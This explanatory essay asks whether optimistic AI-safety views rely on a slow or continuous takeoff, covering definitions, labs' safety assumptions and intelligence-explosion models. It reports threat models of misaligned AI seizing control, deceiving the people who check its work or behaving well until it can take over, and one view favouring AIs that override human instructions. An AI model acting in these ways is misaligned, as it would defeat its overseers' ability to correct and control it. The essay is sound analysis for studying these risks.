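# Do optimistic AI scenarios all depend on a slow, continuous takeoff?

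## What takeoff means and why its speed has several measures

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People are interested in how takeoff will go largely because they worry about alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Unlike a misaligned chatbot, a misaligned superintelligence might be impossible to switch off, so it matters how much practice and warning people get before they face one.

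Many people who expect advanced AI to go well rely on three hopes. The first is iterative alignment, in which developers find and fix alignment failures in current systems and apply the lessons to the next. The second is AI-assisted safety research, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors safe. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan…* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes "use AI to make AI safe" as the plan at every AI company. The third is that failures or accidents short of catastrophe will serve as warning signs, alerting developers, governments or the public to a danger while they can still act.

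All of this seems to take time, so some people conclude that a fast or sudden takeoff would defeat all three hopes. Optimists and pessimists would then be arguing about a single quantity. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, comes close to this view in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. Cotra suspects that many relaxed observers now expect human-level AI within a few years but still think it will take very long to transform the physical world. In Cotra's view, disagreement about how long that transformation will take underlies disputes over whether misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct, whether the first country to build advanced AI could dominate the rest, and whether to slow AI down. But a takeoff can be "slow" in at least five senses.

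### What "slow" can mean

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is the number of months or years takeoff lasts. This requires a start point and an end point, and Cotra calls the usual ones slippery. The people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soonest often have a mild version of it in mind, so the takeoff they predict is longer. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* models takeoff and defines its endpoints by how much work AI could automate. Its main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

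Takeoffs also differ in the size of the step from one system to the next. A company can make the same progress in a year through twelve small releases or one big one, but only the small releases provide intermediate systems to study. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if AI systems that improve AI produce larger jumps per release, society loses the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems.

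Another measure is how smoothly capability rises relative to inputs. Takeoff is continuous if capability rises in small steps as developers' computing power and research effort grow, and discontinuous if it jumps between one system and the next without a matching jump in inputs. Google DeepMind's safety planning assumes roughly this kind of continuity. The assumption doesn't limit speed, because the inputs can themselves grow explosively. A LessWrong post, *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, criticizes the years-long use of "slow" for a smooth path that could well be quicker, because AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas on a sharp path nobody makes serious use of AI for that work until near the end. One reply fairly objects that the smooth path may reach superintelligence at an earlier date and still take longer to get there from human level, so the date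 of arrival and the length of takeoff need separate names.

Some participants care more about how many developers are near the front. Davidson expects a fast takeoff to leave less time for progress to spread, which would make it more likely that one actor gains a decisive advantage. But the link is loose, since six companies could all go through takeoff in a single summer, and a lone government project could take ten years.

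Finally, takeoffs differ in how visible they are to outsiders. Cotra measures this by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the average pace of the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, would fit into one calendar year once AI does all the scientists' intellectual work. In the classic fast scenario, AI software becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely moves, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. Cotra adds that AI's cognitive ability would climb smoothly throughout. Staff inside the companies would therefore see rapid but continuous progress, while everyone else would see a sudden jump.

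### Two invented cases

Suppose a company releases a new system every two weeks, each 20 per cent more capable than the last, on an index where a good human professional scores 100. AI systems do most of the research, so research effort grows with capability, and no release surprises the engineers who built the previous one. Starting from 100, the index passes 1,000 after 13 releases. This takeoff is continuous, because each step is small, and it takes six months. If the company needs three months to understand and fix an alignment failure, it will have released six more systems by then, the latest about three times as capable as the one that failed.

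Now suppose that a laboratory with the same computers and staff as last year finds a new training method. Its previous system stood at 60 and its next one stands at 200. For eight years after that, nobody gets past 220. This takeoff is slow in calendar time, since AI is still not far beyond human level after eight years. But it is very abrupt in step size, and nobody had a system at 100 or 130 to practise on. If people cannot stop or correct a system at 200, its release was the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone builds a system that people could not stop or correct if it were misaligned, and the eight years come too late to help. If they can, developers have eight years to study it.

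Neither story settles how many developers were near the front or how much the public knew.

### Four attempts at a definition

Before anyone called it takeoff, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The modern dispute over its speed took shape in a 2008 blog debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" meant that a single AI would pull far ahead of everything else. In *Hard Takeoff*, posted a day later, he argued that an AI improving itself would either fizzle out or explode, with only a narrow "keyhole" between the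 two for a pace that humans could follow.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's position as a gradual revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades. This correctly conveys how widely Hanson expected the change to spread, but understates how abrupt he thought it could be. Hanson noted that growth in human history had accelerated in three sudden jumps, and thought past trends were reason to watch for another, in which the world economy would shift over several years to growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. In his closing post, *Wrapping Up*, Hanson wrote that the main disagreement was about locality, or whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content that many developers share, the whole sector can grow very quickly while no project gets far ahead. Yudkowsky replied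 that this missed the harder problem, which was that AIs could keep pace with each other and still collectively leave humans behind. The founding dispute about "fast" takeoff was therefore largely about the number of developers, and even if Hanson had been right on that point, it would not have shown that people could keep up.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined the speed of takeoff by the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom called takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Usage has changed a lot since then. Planned Obsolescence contrasts a fast takeoff lasting months with a slow one lasting a few years, both of which would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

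In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by growth in world output instead of elapsed time. By this measure, takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually comes first, and that a worse version of AGI would already be enormously useful. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in recent times, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside ordinary experience. Christiano has compared it to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. One reader of *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* calculated that, at 100 times the speed, 150 years of change would take a year and a half.

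Davidson turns the test into a scale by dividing the time world output takes to double by the time the next doubling takes. A ratio of 2 or less counts as slow and a ratio of 4 or more as fast. Growth has rarely been fast by this measure. The ratios were between 2 and 3 from 1100 to 1913 and have stayed below 2 since. Davidson's best guess was that the AI transition would bring a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with a more than 20 per cent chance of one above 8.

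A takeoff that passes the test could still feel fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. The figures below show each year of this scenario, with human output held at 100 units.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
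| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in the human part of the economy completes the doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. At the end of year 2, a finance minister would have seen one very good year. Three years later, the economy would be more than three and a half times as large.

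### Danger may come before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster of AI progress, objected to measuring takeoff by economic output. He argued that people need to know when the point of no return comes, which is when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Economic growth and the point of no return both result from AI capability, but each may depend on different skills and follow them after a different delay, so Kokotajlo saw no reason why the two should coincide.

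He gave several reasons to think that danger could come first. Speeding up the whole world economy requires AI cheap enough to replace millions of workers, along with new products, new factories and success in competing with entrenched firms. A political takeover might need only one brilliant system that costs a million dollars a day to run. An unaligned AI might need even less, because it could persuade the people in charge that the safety method used on it had worked when many respected humans were already saying so.

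Kokotajlo also made a weaker argument from history. By 1700, he said, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. A critic replied with population figures that suggest growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, but the argument about delays does not depend on it.

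Two of his scenarios show how misleading the output test can be. In one, useful AI goes undeployed for years, the public is alarmed, many developers are at the frontier and there are plenty of warning signs, but growth then jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent a year, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test. In the other, a government requisitions the country's big computing centres and builds a single AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI outmanoeuvres its opponents and the point of no return passes. Yet it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff counts as slow.

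Davidson accepts much of this, although he reports output measures. He separates capability takeoff, how quickly AI itself improves, from impact takeoff, how quickly AI changes the world. He gives more weight to measures of capability because economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do. In one of his examples, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned AGI seizes control by force. Governments in that case could not rely on visible economic upheaval to alert them, which is most damaging to the hope that depends on warning signs.

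Kokotajlo proposed defining slowness by the conditions that matter before the point of no return: warning signs, a variety of AI systems, wide awareness of the risk, many competing projects, and a world that AI has already made strange. These are sensible things to track, but defining slowness by them would beg the question here, because a slow takeoff would then include warning signs whatever the facts are. Calendar time, step size, smoothness, the number of developers and visibility to outsiders can each be specified without first deciding whether any of the hopes succeeds.

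To judge whether the three hopes all depend on takeoff speed, we therefore need to ask whether each one requires a slow takeoff and, if so, in which sense of "slow". If all three require the same kind of slowness, it is a shared precondition, a condition that several routes to a good outcome all need, so they tend to fail together when it does not hold. If they require different kinds, a takeoff could ruin one hope without affecting the other two.

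## Where optimists say they rely on gradual progress

Several prominent optimists say outright that they rely on gradual progress, so it isn't a hidden assumption in their arguments. They mean different things by "gradual", though, and parts of their arguments would hold even if progress jumped suddenly.

### Shah and the 2019 interviews

The clearest admission comes from Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He wrote in *Alignment Newsletter #80* that three of his reasons for optimism were "quite weak" if takeoff is discontinuous. He was summarizing his own interview with the research group AI Impacts, one of five it held in 2019 with researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety.

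Shah's most important reason for optimism was that researchers would see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He also expected AI systems to become easier to interpret as they adopted human concepts. He guessed that a system ten times as intelligent as people would probably still think in terms they could understand, so they could oversee it and then delegate the alignment of much stronger systems to it. And he worried less than most researchers about developers racing each other. He thought a developer that went a little faster would gain a little more power over the future but add a little more risk of extinction, a bad trade for everyone.

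A jump would weaken all three arguments. If a system has no close predecessors, nobody can see its problems in advance. The system ten times as intelligent as people might never exist to help align its successors. Developers would also have a much stronger incentive to race if a small lead could become decisive, and Shah said he would worry more in that case.

Iterative alignment and AI-assisted safety research are both on this list. Warning signs matter too. Shah added that most of his optimism came from expecting some that the machine learning community wouldn't ignore, and from doubting that the arguments for AI risk were watertight. Those doubts don't depend on takeoff speed. He also left off the list of weak reasons his expectation that future systems would be bundles of learned heuristics, without the neatly separable goal that many classic arguments for AI risk assume.

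Shah put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at around 90 per cent, even without extra work by people who focus on the long-term future. For a discontinuous takeoff, he put the chance of doom at 70 per cent, with far more uncertainty. If both figures are right, he gave discontinuity at most about a one-in-seven chance, because 70 per cent of one seventh is the whole 10 per cent risk. If he gave it one in ten, the risk in all other cases was only about 3 per cent. Shah has warned people not to take the numbers too seriously, and said he might have answered 80 or 95 per cent at another time of day, but no plausible rewording would close the gap between 3 and 70 per cent.

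*Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that all five researchers seemed to expect a takeoff without discontinuity. Bergal's notes support this for Shah, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson, but contain nothing from the fifth, Ernest Davis.

The others relied on gradual progress to different degrees. Gleave doubted that anyone would build an AI that could start without resources or legal protection and still fight all of humanity. He conceded that discontinuous progress could produce one, but saw little reason to expect such progress. Christiano relied on gradual progress less directly. As Shah's newsletter summarizes his view, the argument for doom could fail in many places: there may be no problem, a little effort may fix it, or people may agree not to build the dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough, and none requires a slow takeoff by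 definition, although agreeing not to build something is easier with more time.

Shah cared about the size of the steps in AI progress and would accept quick ones. He said in his interview that takeoff was "not necessarily slow in calendar time" and preferred the word "gradual". He pictured an AI at twice human level, then one at three times, then one at four. It would worry him if people had an AI at twice human level for a few months and then somebody suddenly deployed one at 10,000 times human level.

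Bergal called gradual development "a pretty big crux", but linked it to a second disagreement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, generally expected human-level AI to arrive fast and possibly discontinuously. They also expected developers who found a fault to patch over it and redeploy the system, whereas Shah thought developers would fix the underlying problem. He called this difference a likely crux and said he didn't know why people's intuitions about it differed. A pessimist could therefore agree with Shah that progress will be gradual and still expect every fix to be a patch that fails on a stronger system.

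### Google DeepMind's assumption

In Shah's later work, the same reliance on small steps became a planning assumption. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI and name five assumptions behind it:

- Developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm, which relies on learning and search with growing amounts of computing power and data.
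- AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable humans.
- Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and it could plausibly come by 2030.
- AI that automates research could set off accelerating progress.
- General capabilities will not make large jumps if computing power and research effort grow continuously.

They call the last of these "approximate continuity" and take it to mean that developers can also roughly predict general capabilities from computing power, research effort and data.

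The company relies heavily on gradual progress, which lets it test its methods on each system and catch mistaken beliefs that only show up as capabilities improve. It can also prepare for the capabilities that current trends point to, for example by hardening its sandboxes before models become able to copy themselves out. The company can then leave some problems for later, including the novel risks of superintelligence. Shah and colleagues think that if a single step led from current chatbots to AI that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

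The team can tolerate smaller surprises. A model may improve suddenly as long as it doesn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. Such surprises must also be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and must affect a narrow skill instead of everything at once. The team thinks the evidence shows that bigger jumps are rare. They found only a few tasks on which a model went from chance to over 90 per cent. They describe two, a set of maths word problems for GPT-3 and a test called Hindsight Neglect for GPT-4, and both gains followed an increase in training compute of about tenfold or more. Their case for continuity assumes that the current paradigm continues. They admit that this record might be no guide to a new one, in which case they would have to rethink the whole approach.

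Progress can be continuous and still be fast in calendar time, so people might have very little time to react once AI systems take over AI research. Shah and colleagues propose handing more of the safety work to AI as well, so that the thought put into preparing for each advance keeps up.

Suppose AI speeds up both research effort and capability progress tenfold, so that a year's progress takes a little over five weeks. Each advance gets as much preparation as before if AI also speeds up safety research tenfold, but less than a third as much if the speedup is only threefold. Google DeepMind's approach therefore relies on small steps to make iterative alignment possible, and on AI-assisted safety research to keep up with fast progress. If AI doesn't speed up safety research enough, a fast takeoff threatens iterative alignment even if it is perfectly continuous.

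Faster AI progress would also shorten planning horizons. In the LessWrong post *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah says his team often looks three months to five years ahead. At ten times the current pace, five years of progress would take six months.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Shah again in December 2025. Speaking for himself, Shah still expected capabilities to rise smoothly relative to inputs. He thought an intelligence explosion would probably take years, because the first automated researchers would be expensive and inefficient. But he named two possible exceptions to this smooth progress. A model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot between versions, because small changes in the last stages of training can have big effects. Governance could also fall behind. Shah argued that safety research is so similar to capabilities research that AI should speed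 up both, but that governance needs different skills and society may be unwilling to use AI for it.

If Shah is right about governance, the usefulness of warning signs depends on calendar time much more than the success of iterative alignment does. Researchers with AI help could perhaps study a failure and fix it in a week, while a legislature would probably still be arranging hearings on it.

In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Shah calls his reasons for optimism "disjunctive", meaning that they don't all have to hold. His main reason is that he finds no argument strong enough to show that catastrophic misalignment is the default outcome. For example, developers might accidentally train AI to deceive them, but because they train it on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, he thinks it would more naturally learn to grab short-term reward than to plan a takeover. This argument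 would also apply in a fast takeoff, provided the training methods stayed similar. Even gradual progress leaves a problem that Shah acknowledges. Developers will have tested their safety methods only on AI that can't take over, but the methods will have to work on AI that can, and an AI might behave well until it crosses that line.

### OpenAI's "continuous world"

OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment*, online by March 2025, that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

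OpenAI bases its safety policy on this view. In a discontinuous world, it argues, developers can only practise for the sudden jump by treating current systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this with the language model GPT-2, which it at first declined to release for fear of malicious uses. In a continuous world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so OpenAI releases systems step by step and studies how people use them. It says observers saw ChatGPT's release as either a setback or a chance to learn, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

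OpenAI also says that step-by-step release gives society time to adapt. This is a separate benefit, and it depends on the time between releases as well as the size of each step. A company can learn from twelve small releases in a year, but it's much less clear that schools, courts or regulators can adapt to all twelve. OpenAI doesn't say how far apart the releases would need to be.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that "continuous" is ambiguous. It might mean that new systems fit the trend people would have extrapolated from past data. But OpenAI also expects AI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, starting within a few years, and MIRI thinks that would take new processes such as recursive self-improvement. MIRI adds that being able to predict a dangerous situation doesn't make it safer. This is a good objection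 to relying on predictability alone, but it is weaker against relying on learning from intermediate systems, which is the benefit OpenAI stresses most.

More recent statements from OpenAI are less relaxed about pace. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI says that empirical safety work could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI approaches recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist went further in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the past three years, with AI increasingly driving its own development. By "jumps" he doesn't seem to mean breaks from the trend, since he describes AI growing steadily more intelligent as computers get larger. But he no longer assumes that the pace will be manageable by itself. He believes that no lab has solved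 alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### Karnofsky's human-level stage

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that the world has a more than 10 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He divided the task into two stages.

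First, developers have to build AI that is powerful, roughly human-level and safe. Karnofsky thought this might be easy, but might also be extremely hard. Training on large amounts of human writing could give a model a well-developed idea of what its supervisor wants, and a little more training might make the model act on it. Developers could also train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments in depth.

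The second stage is to stop anyone from deploying AI so dangerous that the world couldn't recover from it. By then, safe human-level AIs might greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The safe AIs could do alignment research, gather evidence of danger, and help monitor and enforce standards. Karnofsky didn't think safety research would have to keep up with capabilities research for long, because one widely usable solution or one decisive demonstration of danger might be enough.

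Karnofsky raised the possibility that AI could become very powerful relative to its supervisors so quickly that people would face the harder version of the alignment problem without any aligned human-level AI to help them. He called this plausible but had seen no reason to think it more than 50 per cent likely. He expected a takeoff that was explosive by historical standards, perhaps with only months between human-level AI and far more capable AI, but argued that human-level AIs could do a lot of work in those months. A million copies working at human speed for three months would put in 250,000 years of labour.

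A key question for Karnofsky was whether the feedback loop in AI research would mainly produce more human-level AIs or make each AI more capable. More human-level AIs would keep the problem closer to one that people can supervise, but if each AI mainly became more capable, the human-level stage could end before anyone had made much use of it. His argument therefore requires a human-level stage in which enough useful work gets done. That could happen in a short takeoff, but not if AI jumps past human level. He has also written a success story that assumes a more discontinuous takeoff.

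### Speed as the main disagreement

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote in 2022 that he had only just appreciated how much takeoff speed affects what safety researchers should do. If takeoff is slow, he argued, AI already matters a great deal before AGI arrives. Many alignment problems then show up in systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and companies work hard on them for commercial reasons. Researchers who worry about catastrophe should look for the problems that companies will miss. If takeoff is fast, the risk of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it is now, and those researchers have to do most of the work themselves. Shlegeris later wrote that this point still explained many disagreements about AI safety.

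One reader objected that developers train systems to conceal their problems by default, so the risk might never look more obvious, even in a slow takeoff. This means a slow takeoff might not produce the visible problems that Shlegeris expected, though it doesn't show that speed is irrelevant.

In 2025 Shlegeris listed his disagreements with MIRI and grouped several as "substantially downstream of takeoff speeds". These included whether AI companies could substantially reduce the risk without much government help, and what people should ask governments to do. But the first item on the list fits that description poorly. As Shlegeris understood him, Yudkowsky would expect disaster even if the world paused for ten years with AGI available to help align superintelligence. If that is right, Yudkowsky's pessimism comes mostly from how hard he thinks alignment is, and a slower takeoff wouldn't change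 his mind much. Another participant thought Shlegeris had overstated this, and that Yudkowsky would think such a pause noticeably improved the odds but would still expect failure.

In 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill also attributed some of his optimism to takeoff speed, while defending his critical review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, AI will advance as much in one year as it would in three to five years at the current pace. Some people expect ten years' worth of progress or more. If developers needed three months to fix an alignment failure, AI would advance in that time by 9 to 15 months' worth of today's progress at MacAskill's pace, or by two and a half years' worth at ten times today's pace.

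MacAskill thought this might well explain much of the difference in optimism between himself and people such as the researcher Carl Shulman, who share most of his outlook. He has put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, but he also gave much larger explosions a 10 to 20 per cent chance and said he could completely change his mind. When he argued against Yudkowsky and Soares, he asked how anyone could be so confident that all the safety work done before superintelligence, including work aided by near-AGI systems, would be insufficient. That question would still be open if everyone accepted his estimate of the pace.

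### What a sharp takeoff would defeat

Byrnes (2025), a pessimist, gives the fullest account of how a sudden takeoff could make many safeguards fail at once. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects a new AI paradigm, more brain-like than today's language models, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, possibly within a single training run. He thinks most of the usual safeguards would then fail.

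| Safeguard | Why Byrnes expects it to fail | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from deployed systems | Developers may not deploy the new kind of AI at all before it is superintelligent | Sudden progress |
| Testing | An AI that keeps learning may fail a test of its abilities and work out the answer later | Continual learning |
| AI-assisted alignment research | By the time the new AIs can help, they will find it much easier to invent superintelligence | Short useful stage |
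| Public evaluation of risks | Publishing how the AI works speeds up the takeoff, and secrecy prevents public evaluation | Method that others can copy quickly |
| Regulation | Tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI | Cheap training |

Byrnes concedes that one group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could deliberately go slower, but he thinks this would gain months at best. He sees more promise in drastic action by the first group to have such an AI, or in AIs that have good motives and do what they think is best rather than simply following human instructions.

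The list strongly supports the idea that many hopes could fail together, but speed is only one of the reasons. Regulators might cope with a sudden jump that required an enormous data centre, because they would have only a few companies to watch, but they would struggle with even a slow rise in capabilities if thousands of groups could train dangerous AI cheaply. Byrnes also gives a reason to distrust AI help at any pace of progress: an unaligned AI won't care about solving alignment, and may only try to impress or deceive the people who check its work.

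His scenario would also break two of Google DeepMind's assumptions, because a new paradigm would replace the current one and past smooth progress would no longer be much of a guide to future progress.

### What optimists leave implicit

Shah, Google DeepMind and OpenAI explicitly state that they assume gradual progress, and they say what depends on it. Karnofsky, Shlegeris and MacAskill treat the pace as an open question, and Karnofsky and MacAskill give rough odds or estimates.

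Byrnes makes a better case that many others hold the assumption without acknowledging it. He guesses that more than 95 per cent of people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He writes that many of them agree, when asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways first, but answer every other question about the future as if that won't happen. This is one critic's impression of his colleagues, not a survey finding, but Google DeepMind's explicit statement about the current paradigm is the kind of statement he finds missing elsewhere.

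Optimists also tend to leave the need for calendar time implicit. OpenAI wants society to have time to adapt but gives no minimum, and Christiano hopes people might agree not to build dangerous AI but doesn't say how long an agreement would take. The Google DeepMind paper explicitly states that research might have little calendar time, but it leaves governance mostly outside its scope, and Shah himself now expects the shortage to do the most harm there.

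Not all pessimists accept that the dispute depends on takeoff speed. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd summarizes MIRI's risk model in three steps: people develop AI that is better than human and pursues goals on its own, its goals don't match human goals closely enough, and some kind of doom follows. Herd adds, "Pace of takeoff doesn't matter." On this account, evidence of a gradual takeoff need not make MIRI any more hopeful, even though evidence of a sudden one should make Shah far more pessimistic.

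## What would make AI progress fast or sudden

Two mechanisms could produce the takeoffs that would undermine Shah's optimism. AI systems might take over AI research and build better AI researchers, so that the research keeps speeding up. Or somebody might discover a new kind of AI that is much easier to improve than today's. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a rough formula that covers both, in which the rate at which AI improves equals the effort that goes into improving it (optimization power) divided by how strongly it resists improvement (recalcitrance). AI systems doing AI research would raise the effort, and a new kind of AI would lower the resistance.

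### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain how the feedback would work. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The loop they describe runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research tasks, faster and better than people can.
2. A company can run many copies of these systems, so its effective research workforce grows.
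3. The larger workforce finds more software advances, such as better algorithms, training data and training methods.
4. The company uses these advances to build AI that is better at research or cheaper to run, and puts it to work at step 1.

If the loop is strong enough, it causes a software intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress that needs no extra hardware. Better chips also feed back into AI research, but manufacturers take years to design them and build factories, whereas a company can put an improved model to work almost at once.

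AI could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that frontier companies currently employ. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of tests, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens in an attempt at a research task lasting up to eight hours. If that is a day's work for one researcher, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a roughly tenfold error in either direction and assume that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's AI.

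But 20 million researchers would not make progress 20 million times as fast as one, because they would duplicate each other's work and use up the easy ideas. In fields from farming to drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more people. So the loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

Economists measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Software quality here means roughly how little computing power it takes to train or run AI of a given ability. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so quality and effort rise together.

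If r is below 1, the problems get harder faster than the growing workforce can make up for. AI keeps improving, but each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

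Chan and colleagues use a standard model of research to turn this into a forecast. In the model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, because r is λ / β.

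If λ and β take their average values of 1.40 and 1.01, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Software advances now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long, the first nine doublings take about 17 months in total, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

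The table compares this case with two others, which keep β at 1.01 and lower λ.

| | r about 0.6 | r = 1 | r about 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 39 months | 4.5 months | 2 weeks |
| All nine doublings | 12.5 years | 3.4 years | 17 months |

Software ends up about 500 times as efficient in every column. Someone who looked only at the first doubling couldn't tell the three cases apart.

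The calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate gain from adding millions of AI researchers, so it could underestimate how fast progress would be. It could also overestimate the speed, because it ignores shortages of computing power and data.

The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r, and researchers know the two numbers less well than the ratio. If both were half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months by the same method. A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although in practice some of the new researchers would repeat what others were already doing.

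### Where the estimates of r come from

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. They studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (where AI learns by trial and error). In each field, they used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast the software had improved.

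Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, where the 90 per cent interval is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields both include values well below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71. On these figures an explosion looks more likely than not, if nothing else prevents it.

Ho and Whitfill don't much trust their own data. Papers on language models leave out work from other fields that language models use. For example, a type of connection between layers that is now common in language models drew heavily on computer vision research. They also had only an average growth rate of output for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

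Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that software and computing power improved together, so some apparent software gains may have depended on larger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. If such cases are common, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and including them could raise r.

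Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research effort, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, OpenAI's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training software became about three times as efficient. With computing power weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, r is about 0.96, which puts language models just below the threshold instead of comfortably above it.

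Even good data might not settle the matter, because economists developed this model for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. The model sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. It also treats AI mainly as more workers, although a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would.

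### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers rises steeply while the number of chips stays roughly the same, so each researcher gets less computing power for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate in an appendix that OpenAI spends about two-thirds of its research money on computing power and one-third on people. In a common economic formula, extra labour without extra computing power would then count for only a third as much as an increase in both. This would lower the estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63. At those values, the loop would fade and the tenfold acceleration would not happen.

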